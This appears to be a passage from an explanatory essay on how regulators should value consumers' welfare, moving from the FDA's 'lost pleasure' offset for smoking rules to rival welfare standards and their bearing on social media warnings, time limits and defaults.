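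Those three had taken their numbers from the model of present-biased smokers that Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi published in 2001. The model implied that smokers' net gain from smoking less was between 16% and 33% of the value of their better health, an offset of 67% to 84%. The FDA's 70% was near the bottom of this range. The offset is large because even present-biased smokers take some of the future harm into account, so they must get substantial benefits from smoking to do it anyway.

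Gruber himself called the FDA's approach "a misapplication of my work", according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group. His objection is compatible with his model if the model describes how much established smokers choose to smoke but doesn't justify treating their decision to start as sensible.

### Should lost pleasure count at all?

Gruber joined Frank Chaloupka and Kenneth Warner in arguing that the FDA should not count lost pleasure as a cost, as HealthDay's *'Lost pleasure' from smoking not a cost in economic analyses* (2014) reports. They argued that smoking is irrational because most smokers start young and later regret it. They also saw the minimum legal age for buying tobacco as evidence that society already considers the decision to start irrational. Chaloupka had earlier told the FDA that the offset for lost pleasure should not exceed 10%.

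There is little doubt about the facts they rely on. According to Song and colleagues, American smokers start at just under 16 on average, and 88% start before 18. In a 2002 survey, 91% of smokers said they would not have started if they could choose again. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, which reports a 2014 survey, concludes that smokers get little pleasure from smoking and so have little to lose by quitting.

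A cigarette can still be worth something to a smoker who regrets having started. Jin and colleagues treat a past decision to start as a mistake that nobody can undo. A smoker of 50 may wish he had never begun and still reasonably want a cigarette this morning, because going without would make him miserable. Relief from withdrawal is a poor sort of pleasure, since he needs it only because he smokes, but he does lose something when he can't have it. A teenager who never starts because of a warning label has no withdrawal to relieve. An offset close to zero is therefore much easier to defend for people who never start than for those who quit.

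Regret doesn't prove that someone chose irrationally. Levy and colleagues describe a model in which people can find out how easily they become addicted only by smoking, so some take a reasonable risk and become addicted. The economist W. Kip Viscusi is also sceptical of what people say they want. He notes that almost half of Los Angeles residents say they would like to move out of the city, but they stay. The comparison is not fully convincing, because smokers often do quit for a short time before they start again.

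Another argument for ignoring lost pleasure is that counting it would lead to absurd results elsewhere. Slides from Economics for Health (2012) give the example that regulators would also have to count what drunk drivers lose from drink-driving laws. But regulators could count that loss and still justify the laws, because the deaths of other road users would far outweigh the drivers' lost convenience.

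At the other extreme, some writers want regulators to count adults' entire consumer surplus. In the Reason Foundation's *Consumer Surplus in the FDA's Tobacco Regulations*, the economist Pierre Lemieux accepts that children have no proper consumer surplus but argues that regulators must not assume away part of adults' surplus. A summary of his study, RealClearPublicAffairs' *Consumer Surplus in the FDA's Tobacco Regulations* (2019), adds that there is no scientific reason to let officials replace ordinary people's preferences with their own.

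Viscusi's finding that smokers know the health risks, and may overestimate them, gives this position some support. He made the point to the FDA in a comment that tobacco companies paid for, though they had not funded his research. If smokers exaggerate the harm, better information might lead them to smoke more. But people can know the odds of lung cancer and still misjudge how hard it will be to quit, or know both and lack the self-control to act on them. Lemieux's distinction between children and adults is also less clear than it seems, because most adult smokers became smokers as children.

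Levy and colleagues reject both extremes. They argue that if smokers are irrational, economists should work out how to measure irrational people's welfare instead of measuring only their health. They would estimate how much people would smoke if fully informed and free of self-control problems, and value any change in smoking by that standard. The right offset would then depend on how smokers make decisions. This position seems the most defensible in principle, but Levy and colleagues admit that it requires a demand curve nobody can observe.

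### Using some smokers as a standard for the rest

Jin and colleagues tried to estimate that curve from the behaviour of highly educated Americans aged 30 to 45, who they assumed came closest to making informed decisions about smoking. On this basis they assumed that 5% of fully rational people would start smoking, and that those smokers would have 16 cigarettes a day. They then applied these habits to the whole population, while allowing for existing smokers' addiction.

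By this standard, rational smokers would have bought 72% as many cigarettes in 2010 as Americans did. Smokers ignored an estimated 96 cents of harm from the last pack they bought, while several other estimates put the total harm from an average pack at $20 to $30. These figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that smokers already take much of the harm into account, or that addiction makes them willing to tolerate it.

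Jin and colleagues applied the method to public information about smoking from 1964 to 2010 and to an imaginary set of future FDA regulations lasting until 2040.

| | Information policies, 1964–2010 | Imagined future regulations, 2010–2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit to consumers | $573 billion | $100 billion |
| Implied offset | 94% | 33% |

Even with an offset of 94%, the remaining 6% was worth $573 billion, while Jin and colleagues roughly estimate that the policies cost $6.5 billion. The offsets are uncertain, because the researchers calculated them by comparing their estimate of net benefits with a separate estimate of the value of lives saved, and they warn that the two come from quite different approaches.

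Their standard for rational smoking is also open to question. Educated people tend to have more money, and people with more money will pay more to protect their health. A poorer smoker with perfect self-control might therefore still smoke more than an educated one. The results also depend on how strongly smokers respond to prices. Across the range of responses that Jin and colleagues tried, the estimated benefit of the past policies varied from $382 billion to $1.1 trillion.

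They also point out that a regulation can make cigarettes less pleasant for people who keep smoking, a loss the FDA's deduction left out because it covered only people who stop or never start. In tests, some of the proposed warnings made people feel "disgusted or grossed out". If labels or changes to the product reduced the value of each remaining pack by $1, smokers would lose $163 billion by 2040, more than the $100 billion benefit. The $1 is only an illustration, though smokers of premium brands pay at least that much extra for cigarettes they like better.

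### Taxes as help with self-control

A tax also makes smoking less attractive, but the government can spend the revenue on something useful. Economists traditionally justified cigarette taxes by the harm that smokers do to others. Gruber and Köszegi argued that a tax can also benefit smokers themselves if they are present-biased.

Suppose each pack does $25 of harm, the middle of the $20 to $30 range. A smoker who gives the future 10% less weight than he would when planning ahead ignores $2.50 of that harm, so a $2.50 tax would correct his mistake. If he gives the future 40% less weight, the tax would have to be $10. This calculation leaves out habit and ordinary impatience, but it shows why a small disagreement about self-control can lead to a large one about tax. Gruber and Köszegi therefore estimated a range of suitable taxes.

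Evidence that smokers cut down before a tax increase can't show whether they are present-biased, because rational addicts would cut down too. The distinction matters for welfare because a tax can only make a rational, fully informed smoker worse off, but it might make a present-biased smoker better off.

Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this by comparing how happy people said they were under different cigarette taxes. They found that higher taxes made likely smokers happier but had no such effect on other people. Studying only current smokers would have missed everyone who had quit because of the tax.

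The result is hard to explain if smokers are rational and fully informed. But governments may raise taxes when they ban smoking in bars or pay for help with quitting, and those measures could also affect likely smokers more than others. An average gain could hide losses among people who keep smoking and have less to spend on everything else. Happiness surveys also leave out longer life, one of the main benefits of quitting. They are better evidence about whether people enjoy their lives more after a tax than about the tax's total effect on welfare.

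### What the FDA does now

The FDA abandoned its 70% figure in May 2016, when it published the final rule on cigars and e-cigarettes. It calculated how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs, but no longer put a value on the benefits themselves. Levy and colleagues observe that this avoided the question of lost pleasure.

The agency took the same approach when it tried again to introduce graphic warnings. The FDA's *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2020) calculates that the benefits would cover the costs if the information on each pack were worth about one cent. This test works only if the information is worth more to smokers than any enjoyment the pictures spoil. Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule* reports that a federal appeals court has upheld a delay to the warnings because the FDA had probably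 exceeded its authority by adding two new warnings.

In January 2025, the FDA proposed a much more drastic rule that would limit cigarettes and some other smoked products to 0.70 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigarette Nicotine Cuts Proposed in Last-Minute FDA Rule* (2025). The aim is to keep people who try cigarettes from becoming addicted and to make quitting easier for those who want to.

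The accompanying analysis, the FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes and Certain Other Combusted Tobacco Products*, again puts a dollar value on the benefits, about $1.1 trillion a year. It covers costs to consumers under three headings: withdrawal, the one-time cost of searching for other products, and changes in utility. The withdrawal section considers people who quit tobacco separately from those who switch to low-nicotine cigarettes. The utility section discusses many of the issues from the earlier dispute, including starting to smoke in adolescence, regret and nicotine's role in consumer surplus.

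The exact offset matters less here than it did for warning labels because the benefits are so large. Even if the FDA subtracted 99% of them, about $11 billion a year would remain, more than the $1.7 billion that producers are expected to lose. Lost pleasure is more likely to reverse the result if many smokers resemble the fully informed Sam, whose offset is above 100%, or if people who keep smoking strongly dislike the new cigarettes.

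The rule would take effect two years after the FDA issued a final version, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *FDA Seeks Comments on its Proposed Rule on Tobacco Product Standard* (2025). Comments closed in September 2025, and FR Tracker, a regulation-tracking website, still listed the rule as a proposal in February 2026. The FDA does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn it since. Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden's Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* reports that cigarette companies argue the limit amounts to a ban on nicotine, which the 2009 law forbids.

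Meanwhile, the agency has relaxed its regulation of other nicotine products. Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice (2026) report in *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* that this could bring hundreds more vapes and nicotine pouches onto the market. If smokers could easily switch to them, they would lose less enjoyment under a nicotine limit on cigarettes, although some of the new products might also attract people who have never smoked.

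### How far tobacco resembles social media

Nicotine causes physical dependence. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that people who stop smoking can become angry, anxious, depressed and restless, and have trouble sleeping and concentrating. These symptoms peak within a week and last two to four weeks. A smoker typically tries to quit six to eleven times over about three years before succeeding. The evidence for anything similar in social media users is weak and mixed.

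Smoking and social media differ much more clearly in deaths. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that smoking kills more than 400,000 Americans a year, and there is no comparable figure for social media. The health gains from less smoking are so large that, under the FDA's method, a policy can be worthwhile even after a deduction of 94% for lost pleasure. If the same method were applied to social media, where the Facebook trials suggest the gains from less use are small, a much smaller deduction could cancel those gains once enforcement costs are included.

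Smokers and social media users also differ in what they want. In the 2002 survey, 91% of smokers would not have started if they had it to do over, while in the campus experiment 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users preferred a world without the app. Many people think they use their phones too much, but people who want to use a product less may still value part of what it gives them. A limit would suit them better than a ban.

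Restricting social media could, in one respect, harm users less than restricting cigarettes. Smokers influence each other, but a smoker who quits will have withdrawal symptoms even if all his friends quit too. If a regulator valued the shutdown of a social platform by how much users would have to be paid to leave while others stayed, it could record a large loss for people who would have paid for the shutdown, like the average TikTok user in the campus experiment.

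## On what grounds can a government choose one measure over another?

Closing TikTok on a campus can count as a gain or a loss depending on which question a regulator asks the students, so the regulator needs a reason to choose one question over another. More data can't provide that reason, because two officials could agree on every fact about Ruth's evening and still disagree about whether to go by her choice, her feelings or her judgement a week later.

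Suppose a government proposes that video apps must stop after an hour a day unless the user has turned the limit off in the settings. Ruth would probably leave the limit on and be glad of it the following week. Owen, who contentedly watches for four hours every evening, would want to turn it off but might not get round to it.

### Leaving people to choose

If consumers' own choices should decide what they get, a principle called consumer sovereignty, the government should drop the rule. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for this principle in *On Liberty* (1859): ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so a society that interferes in purely personal conduct will probably get it wrong. An official who sees three hours of scrolling in a usage log doesn't know that the user is a nurse just off a night shift who can't face anything more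 demanding.

Officials also have their own tastes, and one who prefers opera may find it easy to believe that video feeds are worthless. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, want governments to look beyond people's choices, but even they warn that lobbying, short terms of office and voters' excitement over symbolic issues distort political decisions.

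They also explain why choices alone can't settle the question. Economists who assume that people choose what is best for them can't use those choices to test the assumption. On that assumption, any policy that changes someone's choice harms her by definition, and a person who acts in the heat of the moment and regrets it an hour later has still done what was best for her.

A defender of consumer sovereignty can concede this and still ask whether consumers or governments make fewer mistakes. Consumers are likely to do better when they choose often and soon feel the results. They are less likely to do better with a fatty diet, which may give no warning for years before a heart attack. Scrolling falls somewhere in between, because Ruth feels the bad morning within hours, but no one can go back and spend ten years of evenings differently.

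### More opportunity, whatever people prefer

The economist Robert Sugden defends markets without claiming that people choose well. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he describes the failures of the usual theory of rational choice as systemic and allows that people may not have coherent preferences at all. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. A planner who wants to satisfy the students' preferences has to know which valuation is right, and no fact about the mugs can determine that.

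Sugden's alternative, first set out in *The opportunity criterion* (2004), doesn't require the answer. Under it, a student is well served if she can keep the mug, sell it or buy another at any price somebody else will accept. In the paper's model, rational traders compete to profit from inconsistent consumers, and the economy meets this standard in equilibrium. Godden writes in *"The Community of Advantage" by Robert Sugden*, a review of Sugden's later book, that the view treats people as responsible agents for whom more opportunity is better than less.

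On this view a compulsory cap on scrolling is bad because it removes an option, and a limit that users can switch off is much less objectionable. But people sometimes want fewer options, like the participants in the phone experiment who gave up money to keep a tool for limiting themselves. Sugden could answer that the tool is itself an opportunity, and that a market will supply it if people want it. The limit is an opportunity for Ruth on Monday, when she sets it, but on Tuesday it takes away something she wants, and counting opportunities doesn't tell us which day matters more.

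Some opportunities are also out of reach for anyone acting alone. A student can leave TikTok, for example, but can't choose a campus without it. Someone who cares about opportunity might therefore support a way for students to leave together while opposing a ban. *Taking psychology seriously* criticizes Sugden's criterion differently, calling it a step in the right direction that doesn't take enough from psychology.

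### Measuring the feeling instead

Sugden has also helped make the case for the rival approach. In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explored basing economic appraisal on how people feel, because people make systematic errors in forecasting their feelings. People underestimate how far they will get used to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time.

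Asking people in a survey what they would pay to avoid aircraft noise makes them think about noise, but people who have lived under a flight path for five years mostly think about other things. Kahneman and Sugden therefore considered the day reconstruction method as an alternative to asking for prices. Dolan and Kahneman made a similar argument about illness in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*. The auctions for Facebook accounts may share the problem, since a user who has to name a price for leaving will think about what she would miss.

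Measuring feelings also works when tastes change. Loewenstein and Ubel explain that an economist who relies on preferences has to choose between those of the addict and those the person had before the addiction. An economist who measures feelings can compare how happy the person's life is with and without the addiction.

Their main objection is that people adapt to conditions they would give up a great deal to escape. In one study, dialysis patients and healthy people reported their moods when a device beeped at random times over a week, and the two groups' moods differed only slightly. Yet in other research, many dialysis patients said they would give up over half their remaining years to have normal kidneys. Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues asked people with a colostomy (a surgical opening that diverts the bowel into a bag) to imagine they had ten years to live. The median patient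 would have given up 18 months of that to live without the colostomy.

If only total enjoyment mattered, giving up a year and a half of ten remaining years to live without a colostomy would usually be a bad bargain. Suppose a patient's mood averages 2 points above neutral. Ten years with the colostomy are worth 20 point-years, and eight and a half years without it are worth 17 if the patient's mood stays the same. To break even, the average would have to rise to about 2.35, but people with and without a colostomy report similar moods. A health service that considered only mood would also have little reason to prevent kidney failure or paraplegia, except where they shorten lives.

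Defenders of experienced utility can reply that the measurements are misleading because patients may hide their unhappiness, or rate a mood as "good" only by comparison with their worst days. Loewenstein and Ubel report tests of both ideas. People with Parkinson's disease rated their life satisfaction equally high whether the caller said he was from their clinic or from a local university. In another study, patients and healthy people rated 26 other misfortunes, including dandruff and an unpleasant boss, and the two groups didn't use the scale differently.

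Another reply is that healthy people dread disability because they don't expect to adapt. People who were asked to think about how their feelings had faded after past events raised their estimates of how good life would be with paraplegia or an amputation. But this didn't significantly change how much life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid disability. If their willingness to make these trades had come entirely from a forecasting error, correcting the error should have reduced it. The answers were hypothetical, and people may not adjust such numbers finely, but the result is hard to explain if mood is all they care about.

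The economist Daniel Benjamin and his colleagues tested the same idea with healthier subjects in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012). In one question, people said which of two jobs they would choose and which would make them happier: one paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours' sleep, or one paying $140,000 that allowed six. The two answers to such questions usually matched, but some people chose the option they expected to make them less happy. A sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped explain the choices.

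So people knowingly trade happiness for other things, but that doesn't mean the trade is always good for them. A parent who accepts a duller life for a child's sake is deliberately choosing against her own interest. The pursuit of status can also leave everyone worse off, as it may with luxury brands.

Mitrouchev (2023) doubts the approach for another reason. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, he argues that there is little solid evidence that choice and experience diverge, so economists may have to return to choice as their standard. His scepticism seems excessive for the cold-water experiment but fair for products, since the 2018 Facebook trial found no clear change in momentary feelings.

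Adaptation could also hide a loss from the government considering the hourly limit. If teenagers got used to scrolling their feeds instead after their youth club closed, their moods might look the same as before.

### Setting aside choices made in error

Many economists would rather keep choice as the standard and remove the mistakes from it. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) begin by separating the options from the conditions of choosing, such as the time, the order of a list or the default, to find which choices stay the same when the conditions change. They count one option as unambiguously better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, under any conditions.

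Suppose Ruth always chooses the same way at eight o'clock, and always chooses the same way when she plans a day ahead.

| Options | Planning a day ahead | At eight o'clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed or sitting in silence | feed | feed | The feed is better |
| Walk or sitting in silence | walk | walk | The walk is better |
| Feed or walk | walk | feed | No ranking |

Bernheim and Rangel prove that rankings of this kind never contain cycles, so a planner can use them consistently. But the method does not rank the feed against the walk, which is the comparison the government wants. To rank more pairs, they discard choices in which a person misunderstood the options because of inattention, poor memory or a wrong forecast.

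Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. The choices these visitors make when they have noticed the traffic are a better guide to what they want, since stepping in front of an unseen car doesn't show a wish to be hit. Evidence from psychology or brain research can help identify which choices to discard, but Bernheim and Rangel don't use it to replace choice altogether. By the same reasoning, a regulator could ignore a subscription that someone started without noticing the renewal terms in tiny print, and go by what people choose when they can read the terms.

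A mistake can be hard to correct even after it comes to light. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a study in which people chose between two imaginary operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the other 20% died. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with one of four complications, such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhoea. More than 90% of people said they would prefer each complication to death, yet most chose the first operation. By their own standards, nearly all of those who chose it were mistaken, and the researchers found it very hard to talk them out of it.

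### Which Ruth should decide?

Ruth may fully understand her choice at eight o'clock. She knows she will sleep badly, and she still wants the feed. To overrule her, a planner has to explain why she was a better judge the day before.

Bernheim and Rangel give a reason to favour each of Ruth's choices. When she chooses earlier, away from temptation, her self-control is less likely to fail. When she chooses later, she can feel the reward, which she may have thought about too abstractly before. They point out that asking Ruth which choice should count won't help, because she would have to answer before the evening, and her answer would be one more choice made away from temptation. If somebody challenged that answer, she would have to make another choice about it, and so on without end.

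They do offer a way to favour the planner. If we count only decisions that fix a whole plan at once, not those made step by step, the best plan is whatever the person would have chosen at the start. But the first self's choice prevails largely because we lack evidence of what later selves prefer. Later selves may care about what has already happened, but nobody can observe them choosing between different pasts. This is a weak reason for telling Ruth at eight o'clock that she is wrong.

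### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose steering people with nudges, changes such as reminders and defaults that leave every option open. They say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) sorts the cases by what people want before they are nudged.

Some people have a clear aim and need help reaching it. Sunstein's example is a heart patient who forgets his pills and is grateful for a text message. He compares this to a satellite navigation device, which can find the route better than the driver but leaves the destination to her. Other people admit to a self-control problem, like a smoker who wants to quit and finally does because of the pictures on the packet. Ruth is like the smoker, provided she welcomes the limit both before and after it stops her.

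Owen's case is harder, and resembles Sunstein's example of Mary, who is equally content with a cheap or an expensive health plan, whichever her employer enrols her in. If the hourly limit drives Owen out to the choir and he comes to love it, he will approve of the limit, but if there is no limit, he will approve of his evenings at home. Sunstein accepts that his test gives no single answer in such cases, and suggests looking directly at people's welfare or at what informed people actively choose. The test still rules out some policies, such as one that left Owen miserable in the choir.

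Sugden thinks the phrase "as judged by themselves" has two meanings that Thaler and Sunstein fail to keep apart. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), he in effect contrasts two people. One is a dinner guest who keeps eating cashew nuts until the host takes the bowl away, and then thanks the host. This guest acknowledged the problem himself, but the other man has eaten fatty food for years and sincerely thinks his diet is sensible. An expert may know better, but the man does not think he is making an error, so correcting him is paternalism. By paternalism, Sugden means an intervention intended to correct someone's failure of judgement for that person's own good.

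Sunstein replies that he and Thaler never denied being paternalists, and that the phrase is meant to restrain paternalism by limiting it to people's own ends. He also disputes Sugden's guess that few people admit to a lack of self-control. When he asked about 200 people online, 70% agreed that they had some issue with self-control. But his question began by telling them that many people do, and it mentioned food, tobacco, drink and saving, so most respondents could find an example that applied to them. The phone experiment, in which most people who could set limits kept them to the end, is better evidence.

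According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), Sugden replies that if someone's judgement depends on their situation, we can't use that judgement to decide which situation to put them in. This objection fits Owen's case exactly. It seems much less of a problem for a user who asks for a limit on Sunday, curses it on Tuesday and renews it the next Sunday, because she has been in both situations several times.

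### Is there a rational person underneath?

Infante and colleagues object to correcting choices at all. In their view, doing so assumes that inside each fallible person is a rational agent with stable preferences, trapped in a psychological shell. Economists, they add, describe the shell's errors in detail but never explain how the agent would form its preferences.

"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" discusses Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria, where people tend to take whatever food is most prominent. It imagines a customer called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. If SuperReasoner likes cake and fruit about equally, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent. Removing all of Joe's mistakes might therefore leave his choice as dependent on the display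 as before.

Real choices show the same pattern. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, whatever the time of delivery. It would be odd for next week's snack to depend on today's hunger, but that doesn't show that the healthy snack is the true preference and the unhealthy one a mistake.

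Infante and colleagues accept that some errors are easy to identify, such as paying more for electricity when another company sells the same electricity for less. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a broader defence, that we can hold people's attitudes to a standard of consistency without imagining a second person inside them. This answers the charge of bad psychology but doesn't settle which of two conflicting attitudes should give way. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces economists' disagreement to this question, with some looking for preferences that don't vary with context and others deferring to the consumer.

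A regulator's correction of a user's mistake is easiest to defend when the mistake is about a fact. For example, a user may believe she has been scrolling for twenty minutes when it has been ninety, an error that can be checked with a clock. If she knows how long she has been scrolling and is enjoying herself, she may still be making a bad choice, but there is no comparable error to correct.

### Preference as evidence of welfare

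The philosopher Daniel Hausman avoids part of this difficulty by denying that welfare consists of satisfying preferences. As Infante and colleagues explain, he defines a preference as a judgement that takes account of everything a person considers relevant to a comparison. That can include things unrelated to her own good. She may also have false beliefs, or be influenced by what Hausman calls problematic psychological mechanisms. In each case, she can get what she prefers and be no better off.

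*Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010) also rejects the sum of pleasant moments as a definition of welfare. It argues that economists would still do better to measure preferences than happiness, because people usually consider their own interests when they choose and know a good deal about them. On this view, preferences are evidence of welfare, and we can rely on them when people are well informed and choosing for their own benefit.

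Hausman lists inertia, inattention, conformity, weakness of will and addiction among the circumstances in which preferences are unreliable. Several of these might affect someone using a feed at midnight, so we should trust the price she puts on her account less than the price she would pay for a coat. A similar caution applies to the FDA economists' inference of smokers' pleasure from their purchases.

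We need some idea of what welfare is before we can tell when preferences are good evidence of it. But we don't always need an agreed definition, because people who define welfare differently still agree on many cases, such as that chronic pain and loneliness are usually bad for people. That is enough to judge many policies, but not to decide whether Owen's evenings are wasted. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

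### Putting a price on life satisfaction

Governments have to choose a measure before philosophers agree on one, and some have adopted a single survey question as a practical compromise. In 2021 the UK Treasury published *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal*, which lets officials value a policy by its effect on how satisfied people say they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. The unit is the wellby, a gain of one point on this scale for one person for one year. The guidance recommended valuing each wellby at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices.

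In the 2018 trial, leaving Facebook for four weeks raised life satisfaction by 0.12 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 2 points on the 0–10 scale, that is a gain of 0.24 points. At £13,000 per point per year, the gain over four weeks is worth roughly £240 per person (0.24 ÷ 13 × £13,000). Yet the median user wanted about $100 to leave for the same four weeks. An official would therefore record four weeks off Facebook as a substantial gain using life satisfaction, but as a loss using people's own prices. The £240 depends on treating a memory of the past month as satisfaction felt throughout it, and on applying a British price to American answers, but reasonable adjustments wouldn't make it negative.

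Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives lets them consider purposes and relationships that hourly ratings of mood might miss. It also lets officials compare a park with a bus route. But Loewenstein and Ubel cite research in which people rated their lives more highly on sunny days, or after finding a dime on a photocopier. A large random sample averages out chance events like finding a dime, but it doesn't correct for adaptation, which affects satisfaction as well as mood, as the Parkinson's patients' high ratings suggest. The average also doesn't show whether a policy helped one person a little or helped that person a lot while harming another.

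Loewenstein and Ubel doubt that any single number is enough. They suggest giving a random sample of citizens good evidence about how people feel in different circumstances, and letting them deliberate. A panel on the hourly limit would see the Facebook trials and hear from the nurse, and could still decide that an hour of someone's evening matters more than 0.06 of a standard deviation. But whoever sets the agenda could influence the panel's decision through the order of the evidence, since patients who learn about a treatment's risks before its benefits make different choices from those who learn about the benefits first.

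### When the complaint isn't only about welfare

All of these standards judge a product by whether its users end up better off. Some ethicists think a product can wrong people in other ways. James Williams, a former Google strategist who became a philosopher, also writes about satellite navigation in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018), but his device keeps taking drivers somewhere they didn't ask to go. He argues that people tolerate this kind of misdirection from their phones every day, though nobody would tolerate it in a car.

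Williams distinguishes losing track of a task, such as answering a message, from losing track of the life one wants to lead. He worries most that people will lose the capacities, including reflection, that they need to decide what to want. If he is right, the damage would also undermine standards that rely on reflection, because a user might sincerely approve of a product that had weakened their judgement.

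In *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (2021), Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argue that it is wrong for companies to addict people to social media, because doing so harms users in a demeaning and exploitative way. Unlike a cigarette, a feed adapts to each person's behaviour, so users help to strengthen their own addiction. Many also depend on these platforms for their social lives, which makes it hard to refuse the terms. Clinton Castro and Adam Pham reach a related conclusion in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?* (2020) by applying the philosopher Debra Satz's account of noxious markets, in which the warning signs are vulnerable participants, people who poorly understand or control what they are agreeing to, and serious harm to individuals or society.

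A company could answer that novelists also try to keep readers up past midnight, and nobody calls a thriller exploitative. The comparison has some force, but a thriller ends, and its author can't rewrite the next chapter after seeing which sentence made a particular reader hesitate. The complaint is also stronger when a design relies on an impulse the user rejects, so it applies more clearly to Ruth than to Owen.

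The argument is also a problem for governments, because a default limit works partly through inertia, just as autoplay does. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein argues that nudges do not insult people's agency, because they preserve freedom of choice and many of them, such as calorie labels, inform people. That is a good defence of a clock on the screen, but for the hourly limit, the government would also have to say openly what the default is for and make it easy to turn off, as critics ask companies to do.

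Writers who object to a product as exploitative don't have to show that it lowers anyone's total enjoyment, so small average effects in a trial don't refute them. Their objection can give a government reason to think a design is wrong. But it doesn't measure how wrong the design is, so it is little help in deciding how much enjoyment to sacrifice to get rid of it.

### Why children are different

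Mill limited his defence of liberty to people whose faculties had matured, and hardly anyone defends consumer sovereignty for a six-year-old. Bernheim and Rangel say that a planner might regard young children's decisions as "inherently suspect". If too few reliable choices remain once the suspect ones are set aside, they suggest using the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound.

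A child's choice need not be an error in their sense, though. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child wants something that really is pleasant, for all the reasons a two-year-old can understand. The parent is acting as a guardian, which is openly paternalistic, rather than uncovering what the child truly prefers.

Adults' choices are also a doubtful substitute for those of a 13-year-old. A man of 35 might gladly give up group chats that are the centre of a teenager's social life. Asking the child in adulthood may not settle the matter either, because childhood helps to form the tastes by which the adult will judge it. Adults may be glad of what they grew up with, whether that was a feed or the violin.

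Owen's case raises the same problem, but a guardian can respond to it differently. It is reasonable to want a child to reach adulthood able to enjoy several kinds of life, whichever she then chooses. Loewenstein and Ubel argue similarly about health that people care about the range of things they could do, even after adapting to a narrow one. Sugden's respect for opportunity also fits adults better, since it depends on treating the chooser as responsible for what she does. For these reasons, a 15-year-old's willingness to keep scrolling carries less weight than her mother's would, though that weight should grow as she gets older. Her enjoyment still counts, and she can report it as well as anyone.

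| Standard | What a government needs to know | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | What people choose, pay or demand | Mistakes and the fear of being left out count as benefits |
| Opportunity | Which options people have, alone and together | A binding limit is an option today and a restriction tomorrow |
| Experienced utility | How people feel during and after use, and how they would have felt otherwise | People care about things that barely change their mood |
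| Corrected choice | Which choices rest on a misunderstanding | Plans and well-informed impulses can still conflict |
| Preference as evidence of welfare | Whether people know the facts and are choosing for their own good | Hard cases need an independent view of what welfare is |
| Life satisfaction | How a policy changes people's ratings of their lives | People adapt, and averages hide who gains and who loses |
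| Autonomy and exploitation | How a design influences people, and whether they could reasonably refuse it | There is no amount to set against lost enjoyment |

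## Which measure do social media laws and court cases rely on?

Lawmakers and judges rarely say which of these standards they use, but each way of restricting social media makes sense only under certain assumptions about what is good for users. Someone can support a warning label and reject the assumptions behind a ban, and a jury can award damages without relying on the assumptions behind either policy.

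### Warnings

In 2024 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, called for tobacco-style warnings on social media, and in 2025 California passed a law to show them to users under 18. A warning leaves every option open, so this approach relies on informed choice as the right standard. A warning could help a girl who doesn't know that late-night scrolling is ruining her sleep, but not Ruth, who already knows that, or a student who stays on Instagram because all her friends are there.

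By this standard a warning has to be accurate, because an exaggerated one would mislead the people it is supposed to inform. An accurate label for adults might have to say that leaving Facebook makes people feel only slightly better on average, which is unlikely to discourage anyone from using it.

A simpler approach is to tell people how long they have been scrolling. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes an agreement with US states under which teenagers on Facebook and Instagram will see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and others when their total for the day reaches 60 and 90 minutes. The prompts will alert teenagers who have lost track of time, but still let them continue if they are happy to.

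### Limits and defaults

Optional time limits go further, because they let people hold themselves to a plan even if they later want to break it. Most large platforms and phones already offer limits, but few people use them, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require better tools and regular prompts to use them, or even default limits that users can adjust or turn off.

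If people can't relax a limit, they may come to regret it and abandon the tool. A limit they can dismiss with a tap, as in Apple's Screen Time, hardly restrains them. Allcott and colleagues are studying a compromise in which people can always extend their time but have to wait a few minutes first. If Ruth's temptation fades quickly, a two-minute wait may be enough for her to make the choice she would have made that morning. If she is waiting for a friend's message, she loses only two minutes.

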